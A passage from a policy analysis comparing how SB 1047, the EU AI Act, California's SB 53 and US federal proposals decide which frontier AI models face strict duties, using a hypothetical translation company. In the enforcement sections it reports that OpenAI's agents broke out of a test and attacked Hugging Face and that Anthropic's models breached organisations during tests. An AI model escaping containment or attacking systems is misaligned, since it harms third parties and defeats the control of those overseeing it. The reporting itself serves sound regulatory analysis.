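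Under SB 1047 the translation company clears its own model and tells the state afterwards, whereas under a permit system a developer normally has to wait for an official to decide. A fast track is almost necessary in a permit system, because otherwise harmless models would wait in the same queue as dangerous ones and the office would spend much of its time on applications that hardly need reading.

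An exemption for plain cases works best when an official can judge the system from its purpose and design, without reviewing extensive test results. That is easy for a system that only forecasts the weather. It is harder for the translation model, which is very large and was trained on a great deal of text, presumably including scientific papers. Showing that it has little ability in dangerous fields might require the kind of testing that a fast track is meant to avoid. The office could define plain cases strictly and delay the model, or define them loosely and risk clearing it wrongly. The government would be partly responsible for a bad decision, although the company's own legal exposure would still depend on the liability rules.

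### Hard to prove, easy to claim

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that the exemption exposed developers to penalties over something they could not prove. Ruling out the possibility of a dangerous ability is a demanding standard, particularly for someone who signs under penalty of perjury, and it remains disputed whether any test can show that an ability is absent. Wiener made several concessions. The February version of the bill required a developer to determine whether it could rule out the danger, but from April this step was optional. The Attorney General originally had to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act, but later gained discretion over whether to sue. The 5 June version replaced the duty to rule out the possibility with a standard of "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. It also barred civil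 penalties for violations before 2026.

The opposite worry was that developers could exempt their own models. The bill addressed this with the perjury rule, the repeatable tests and the loss of any exemption that proved unreasonable. These measures mainly deter developers that might otherwise cheat. They do less about a developer that sincerely believes its poor test, and each concession to the first group of critics made such a developer's position safer.

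On 18 June the committee proposed abolishing the exemption, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists an amended bill dated 20 June. The committee disliked self-certification and found it confusing that developers should assess a model before it existed. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and described a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until the developer had determined that the model was exempt.

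The text does not support the Chamber's reading. A developer without an exemption could train its model under the ordinary duties and claim the exemption afterwards, and a separate provision required it to test whether the model qualified. The Chamber could fairly have said that the exemption was hard to get before training, when it would have saved the most money.

The committee's other, more fundamental reason was that the bill assumed models above a certain compute threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. Yet elsewhere in the same analysis, the committee accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations might "end up being completely harmless". Its remedy was to let the Division revise the compute threshold from 2027. That would help once a whole class of models was known to be safe, but do nothing for a harmless model in a class that also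 contained dangerous ones.

After the change, the translation company would still have had to maintain its protocol, submit annual certifications and report incidents for as long as the model was in use. From 2028 it would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before release. Its own tests could no longer have exempted the model, but they could still have reduced what the company had to do, because the bill required only "reasonable" safeguards and a harmless model needs few.

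### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

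No exemption could have answered the objection about small models, because exemptions only remove models from the strict tier. The test of similar performance, which Wiener removed in June, might have covered some small models, though probably not a specialised one with poor general scores. The governor had a better case on large models in September than he would have had in May, because the earlier bill would have exempted a large model that its developer had tested and found harmless, and the final bill would not. Every version would still have covered a powerful general model doing clerical work, because the exemption depended on what a model could do, not how customers used it. California's next law on frontier models, SB 53, centres on published safety frameworks, as do the other state bills that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* discusses.

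## The EU AI Act: a presumption the provider can contest

SB 1047, which never became law, would have let developers clear their own models. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives that decision to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act presumes that a model above a compute threshold belongs in the strict tier, unless the developer submits evidence that convinces the Commission otherwise. This is the main default-and-rebuttal rule for AI now in force.

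The Act calls developers "providers" and its strict tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers of any general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In the strict tier, they must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks (such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

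### From the compute count to a decision

Under the classification rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls in the strict tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is therefore only evidence for the legal test, which compares the model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models.

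When counting compute, the Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data that the provider discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests does not count, so thorough testing can't push a model over the threshold. The Commission also treats whatever a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. This seems to close much of the distillation loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos described.

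According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before a large run and, if the estimate is above the threshold, to notify before training starts. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it.

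When notifying the Commission, the provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated the absence of such risks. Before a rejection, the provider has access to the file, sees a draft of the decision and can respond to it. The Commission must give reasons for accepting or rejecting the arguments, but Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

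The Commission can also move a model up from the lower tier by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the compute used in training. A provider can ask for reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission maintains its decision, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model when required, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

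If the Commission rejects a provider's original arguments, the provider has no comparable second chance. The reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission designated on those criteria, and the provider must present its arguments with the notification, often before there is a model to test. The finished model's test results, which are the best evidence, may therefore arrive after the only stage at which Article 52 provides for submitting them. The Commission could presumably agree to consider a new notification, but its guidelines describe one only for providers whose arguments it has already accepted.

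### What counts as evidence

Because the model may not exist yet, the Commission accepts forecasts. The provider should include the benchmark results it has or predicts, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, the selection of its training data and the tools it is likely to use. It then compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The provider bears the burden of producing evidence, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, makes the same point.

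It is less clear how strong the evidence must be. Article 52 calls for the provider to "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks, which sounds close to proving a negative. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Casting doubt on a presumption is easier than disproving it, but "manifestly" suggests that the doubt must be obvious. The guidelines don't bind providers or the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act, so the first challenge to a rejection may settle the standard.

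The comparison with the most advanced models creates a more serious problem. The Commission expects the threshold for high-impact capabilities to change as models improve and risks evolve. A new model that gives real help with a pathogen could therefore escape the strict tier because other models had become much stronger, even though the pathogen would be as dangerous as before. Designation may not solve this, because it too requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the leading models. The word "impact" gives the Commission some room, since a model with many users could qualify without being especially capable. But to rebut the presumption, a provider mostly has to show that its model is behind the leaders, which is easier than showing that the model is safe.

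A provider might instead concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it has contained the risks. The Commission rejects this argument in advance because such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Safeguards can help the provider meet its duties in the strict tier, but they do not release it from them. This is sensible because users can find ways around safeguards, and a provider outside the tier would have no duty under its rules to check whether they had. Article 52 therefore lets a provider propose a different test of whether its model is among the most advanced, but not change how advanced a model must be to fall within the tier.

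It can be hard to distinguish a limit on a model's abilities from a safeguard. Suppose a provider removes all papers on dangerous pathogens from its training data. The Commission's guidelines list data curation among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities, while the EU's Code of Practice lists the filtering of training data among safety mitigations. The better test is probably whether the finished model lacks the relevant ability even after determined attempts to elicit it. If it does, the filtering has changed what the model can do, and the provider should be able to rely on it when contesting the presumption.

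Presenting arguments does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects them, the strict duties have applied since the model met the legal condition, so a provider gains nothing by drawing out a weak claim. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider cannot recover the time it has already spent complying, so even one with a strong claim depends on how quickly the Commission works.

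### A narrow model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the translation company trains a smaller model than it had planned, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Before it argues about systemic risk, it has to decide whether the model is general-purpose. By the Commission's rough test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. But a model that meets this test is still excluded if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech.

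A model that could only translate would seem to be outside the category for the same reason, even with twenty times as much compute. The company would then not have to notify the Commission or get a decision from it. In effect, the company would clear its own model, as under SB 1047, but without having to file a certification. If the company was wrong and the Commission learned that the model existed, the Commission could designate the model and fine the company.

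A large model trained on a broad range of text will probably also summarise, answer questions and write code. In that case it is general-purpose, and the company has to use Article 52. It notifies the Commission before training and attaches forecasts based on smaller versions of the model, which do well on languages and poorly on biology, cybersecurity and independent work. On a literal reading of the guidelines, the strict duties begin when training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, halfway through the run. A quick decision in the company's favour could therefore spare it most of those duties.

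The company should win on the merits. If compute for frontier systems has doubled every six months, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates, it grew about 16-fold in the two years after the Act entered into force. A model at twice the threshold is then likely to be well behind the leaders. But it may translate better than any of them, and the guidelines do not specify whether a provider must show weaker abilities in every field or only overall. SB 1047's pre-training comparison had the same problem. Since the Act addresses systemic risk, the Commission ought to give little weight to a lead in translation, but the company can't be certain that it will.

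If the company wins, it keeps only the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider. It must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, or if the Commission turns out to have relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. If the company later connected the model to laboratory software, for instance, it would probably have to notify the Commission, which could reverse its decision. SB 1047 had no clear procedure for such a reversal.

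### Substitution inside the strict tier

Providers that stay in the strict tier can still use their own judgement in place of some of its requirements. The Act states their duties broadly, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety and security chapter as independent experts appointed by the Commission. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not. A company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

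The code lets providers set the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must set tiers for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each signatory decides which tiers are acceptable and may proceed only if its model's risks are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation of the model's capabilities and for how accurate similar assessments have been.

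This is close to the system in company safety frameworks, except that the regulator sees more. A signatory must give its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of adopting it. Each later version needs a log of how and why the framework changed. There was no such log when Google DeepMind reworded its thresholds. But the company still decides how much risk the public should bear, because the code does not require the Office to approve a threshold before the company relies on it. If the Office disagrees, it has to object afterwards.

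A signatory can also replace some tests with a comparison. If its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, the signatory doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. It can also skip updating that report every six months if the comparison holds for every identified risk. Even a company's leading model could qualify if it adds little to the risks of an earlier model.

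The protection this gives depends on the reference model. The signatory must know that model well and have no other reasonable grounds to doubt it. Beyond that, the model qualifies if its provider has completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, which only needs to have received it. Any model released before the code was published in July 2025 can qualify without a full assessment under the code, including Claude Opus 4, despite the doubts that led Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards. Comparison avoids repeated work, but it can carry a mistaken judgement about one model over to later ones, as SB 1047's exemption before training could.

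A signatory can also use the same comparison to avoid independent testing before release. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory may go without external evaluators only if its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first condition is looser than this suggests, because models from before July 2025 can serve as references. The second may apply quite often, since the Commission acknowledges that the field of external evaluators is still developing. In either case, the company can rely on its own test instead of an independent one. It must justify the omission in its report, but a shortage of evaluators is not evidence that the model is safe, and a stricter code would have required some other outside check.

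For safeguards, the code specifies the result and leaves more of the method open. A recital, which is an introductory statement of principle, suggests recognising alternative means that are more efficient and achieve equal or better safety or security. The working rule is narrower, allowing a signatory to depart from certain listed security protections if it explains how its alternatives achieve the same objectives. This seems reasonable where the objective is concrete. An auditor can try to break into a server whichever defences the company chose, but it is much harder to establish that two methods of preventing misuse work equally well.

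The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Thieves would gain little from stealing the weaker model. However, the commitment covers fewer models whenever someone releases a stronger model for download, even if the release was unwise. The code also does not specify how to compare two models that are each better at different things.

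### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI Safety unit.

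The AI Office began with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

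In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In early November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, acknowledged that the companies had reported incidents but said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people, that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps not until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests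 for information.

These cases have raised doubts about when the strict duties begin. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. This seems to conflict with the Commission's guidelines, which expect providers to assess risks throughout a lifecycle that begins with the main training run. If the official is right, notification before training gives the Commission early warning but little power to act on it, and the default offers much less protection before release.

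The accounts of enforcement by Bloomberg, Mondaq and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mention no attempt to rebut the presumption. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The Commission has been able to decide such claims since August 2025, but Article 52 requires it to publish only a list of the models in the strict tier, not the arguments it receives or its decisions on them. The companies in the news also have little reason to try, since their models are plainly among the most advanced. A smaller company just above the threshold is more likely to try, and its claim might attract no attention.

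Without published decisions, other providers can't learn what evidence is good enough, and outsiders can't tell whether the Commission is too strict or too lenient. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, which warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The Commission needs the same ability to judge a rebuttal. The regulator still finds out about some incidents from newspapers, so it is not yet in a strong position to check a company's forecast of its own model's scores.

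### Whether to raise the threshold to 10^26

Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, which doesn't require a full revision of the law, and must do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

A company that wants the threshold raised to 10^26 can build its case on that requirement. The Act targets models that match the most advanced, and the code's drafters assumed that its strict duties would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the code, they warned that 10^25 might soon fail to single out those models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. If the compute used for leading models doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so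 a threshold rising at the same rate would have passed 10^26 by the summer of 2026. California's legislators chose 10^26 for SB 1047, and a common figure would spare companies some work. The higher threshold would also let a small regulator concentrate on the few providers whose models matter most.

The argument against a higher threshold is that providers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer have to notify the European Commission, which would have to find any dangerous ones itself and justify designating them. The Commission accepts in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or the software built around them. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 10^26 would need replacing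 in less than two years.

The code's drafters listed a higher threshold and a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption as possible remedies. For a few dozen models, rebuttal seems better, because the Commission would see evidence about each model before lifting the presumption. The present staff could not handle rebuttals for hundreds. Without published decisions or a deadline, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether the process works for even one model. The case for keeping the threshold at 10^25 would be much stronger if the Commission committed to a deadline and published its reasons, with trade secrets removed.

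## US state laws and federal proposals of 2025 and 2026

EU law sets an official presumption that developers can contest. US law mostly uses amounts of compute and money to determine which developers have duties, then lets each developer decide at what point its own models become dangerous. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind. The federal proposals of 2026 would add outside checks on the developer's judgement. They differ most in what happens to a model that nobody has shown to be safe.

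### SB 53 and the laws that followed it

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) write in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that SB 53 has a lighter touch than SB 1047 and lets companies fill in its requirements as they establish best practices.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its basic duties apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The developer must publish a report on each new model and give whistleblowers a way to raise concerns. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk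 of death or serious injury. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the developer assesses its risk thresholds, but does not prescribe any thresholds. The hypothetical translation company, whose model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would come under the law even if tests showed that the model was harmless. The law would require little of it, though, and with revenue below $500 million it would not need a framework. A much larger company would need one, but could choose thresholds that none of its models had reached.

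The penalties are also small. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The penalties apply when a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about compliance or fails to report an incident. A developer that follows a weak framework and honestly concludes that a dangerous model is harmless does not seem to face any penalty. Under SB 1047, it would at least have had to show that its conclusion was reasonable.

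*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check whether they comply. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The law's defenders see it as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and lets public bodies verify their claims. Ten months after the law took effect, the report still leaves some basic matters for California to decide, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls for a stronger system of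 outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government. Singer helped write the 2025 California report that first outlined this approach, so these criticisms probably deserve more weight than the praise.

Updating SB 53 will be slow. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General revise its definitions, but the final version only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

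New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025, she announced a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York will therefore have a dedicated body to look at developers' submissions. But ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, criticizes all three states for requiring frameworks without guaranteeing that they are adequate.

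California has started to move away from this model. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for state-recognised verification organisations, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework". Neither law requires developers to have an audit, so for now they can still evaluate themselves. A developer that has one may find it easier to defend itself against liability claims, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

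On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, not companies, would set baseline standards, and that companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the Legislature agrees, a capability default would fit naturally in the baseline standards. For instance, California could assume that every covered model can help a novice make a pathogen, and require matching safeguards until an independent test that tried hard to elicit this ability showed that a given model lacked it.

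### Regulating companies instead of models

SB 53 combines a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that a law should apply to a developer based on characteristics of the company, such as high spending on AI research, whether or not a particular model has passed a compute threshold.

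Regulating companies according to their spending has clear advantages. Much of the danger arises inside the company, from stolen weights, internal use of unreleased models or research that AI systems carry out themselves. Spending also remains informative when a model gains abilities from inference or later training that a compute threshold misses. And a start-up can tell from its accounts that the law does not apply to it.

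The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports the point about internal use. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which might not have covered it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only of systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

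The weakness of a spending threshold is that spending is an even poorer guide than compute to what a given model can do. A small company might distil a dangerous model from a larger one and stay far below any spending threshold. A company also cannot use a substitute evaluation to rebut the threshold, because no test can show that it has not spent the money. The regulator still needs a way to decide which of a covered company's models call for strict safeguards, and a capability default would have to apply at that stage, as part of the company's duties.

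### Whom the federal proposals would cover

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published on 2 June, welcomed the White House's executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security and urged Congress to build a lasting framework on it. ARI's August blueprint claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier releases on unspecified criteria, whereas Random Lengths News says the federal government leaves companies to police themselves. Both could be true if officials intervene case by case without a published rule. Developers would then be unable to know what evidence would persuade officials to allow a release.

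Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) had published its own proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in June. The two proposals differ in which developers they cover.

| Proposal | Compute trigger | Financial trigger | Who checks the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | For a framework and audit: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in three years. For verification: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | A private auditor; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier |
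| OpenAI | None given; "most capable" models | None given | A federal evaluation centre, private auditors and certified assessors |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million a year, or AI research spending over $1 billion a year | An independent evaluator, with an agency behind it |
| ARI | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers |

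The translation company would fall fully under ARI's scheme if it spent the $140 million for its training run within a year. It would have only the lightest duties under the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic's proposal would cover it only if it were also a large business. Anthropic and ARI both expect that a capability test may later have to supplement or replace the compute trigger.

### The FRONTIER Act: verifiers with their own yardsticks

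The lowest tier of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers every developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. That count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which avoids one of the gaps in older compute thresholds. The higher tiers depend on money, and spending on evaluation counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so a developer just under it could cross it by testing more thoroughly. The EU, by contrast, leaves safety testing out of its compute count.

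A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years. The official would have to try to cover the developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms, but could only raise the thresholds. Since rising efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold, the official could find that the law did not cover some dangerous models and have no power to extend it to them.

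The bill would require developers in the two upper tiers to publish a framework that identifies the risk thresholds they use. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and those requirements could presumably include a capability default. For example, the regulations might set a threshold for help with weapons and treat a model as having reached it until the developer showed otherwise. The bill does not direct the Under Secretary to write such a default.

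Each developer in the top tier must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence. The IVO checks whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

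This makes a substitute evaluation easier to pass in one respect, because a developer could succeed by showing that its model was very useful without showing that it was safe. A model that gave real help with a pathogen might qualify if its expected medical benefits were large enough. Weighing benefits against risks may be the right way to judge some technologies, but here the developer gets much of the benefit while other people bear the risk, and the bill does not specify how to weigh the two.

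Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of its plan adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. An IVO with doubts therefore has good reason to put them in writing. The penalty does less to deter an IVO that misses problems because its methods are poor, at least until a model it verified fails.

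The burden of proof shifts to the government when it wants to stop a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, an IVO must refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, but must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. These limits protect developers from arbitrary orders, but they are the reverse of a cautious default, because a model whose safety is uncertain stays in use unless the Secretary issues an order.

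The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add provisions on containing models. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which would probably rule out much of what California's experts recommended in November.

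On 19 November, Trahan published a different outline that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. A week later, Broadband Breakfast found no new bill text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

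### OpenAI: a missed deadline clears the model

OpenAI wants the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would run the evaluation once it has the staff and equipment. It would test the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and then decide whether to release the model.

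If CAISI failed to finish by a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because a small agency could otherwise delay every release by falling behind. But the rule would let a developer release a model after an unfinished evaluation just as it could after a favourable one. A deadline would be safer if the strict duties applied until the agency decided, as in the EU. The developer could then release the model on time, but with the stricter safeguards.

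A capability default could fit at two other points in the blueprint. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. The regulator could presume that every substantial update needs one unless the developer shows that the update added no dangerous ability and did not weaken the safeguards. OpenAI also proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. It therefore accepts a default against untested systems for government customers, but does not extend it to the public.

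### Anthropic: an agency limited to listed violations

Anthropic's proposal leaves the first assessment to the developer, which would publish a report on its models' risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get an unredacted copy and access to the developer's most capable models, and would then publish a review. The review would cover the quality of the report's reasoning, whether the redactions were appropriate, and any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk.

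Anthropic offers several options for what should follow. In one, a government agency could act on any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in use.

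Remedies could include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the developer and a qualified evaluator then made the same mistake and wrongly cleared a model, the agency could intervene only if it found fault with how they had conducted the evaluation.

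The first three violations already work a little like a cautious default, since a developer without a sound evaluation can lose the right to release its next model. A regulator could strengthen this by presuming significant risk above a stated level of capability, unless an evaluation showed that the remaining risk was low with the safeguards in place. This would require more than the EU does, because the evaluator would have to judge the safeguards as well as the model's capability.

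### ARI: minimum standards that cannot slip

In ARI's blueprint, developers still write their own frameworks and thresholds, but the government sets and periodically revises minimum standards for them. Government examiners check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Private verifiers might later help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

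A capability default would fit more naturally in these standards than in anything in the other federal proposals. ARI would allow technical requirements to loosen as safety science improves, provided that the public's safety margin never shrinks from one cycle to the next. A developer that wanted to replace a default with its own method could therefore have to show that the method preserved the margin. The margin would be a floor in the full sense, because no evaluation could justify going below it. This would work only if the regulator could measure the margin, and Anthropic's experience with its own sixfold safety margin suggests that this is difficult.

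ARI also comes closest to a rule for doubtful cases. When a developer and its examiners disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI says further development or deployment should halt until they resolve the dispute. The developer would bear the cost of delay, which could be very high if examiners raised weak objections, so the rule would need a quick way to settle disputes. ARI proposes a similar mechanism for emergency orders, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

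### Evaluator shopping

All of these schemes rely to some extent on outside evaluators, and a developer that can choose its evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". It can lead to an independent body giving a false clearance.

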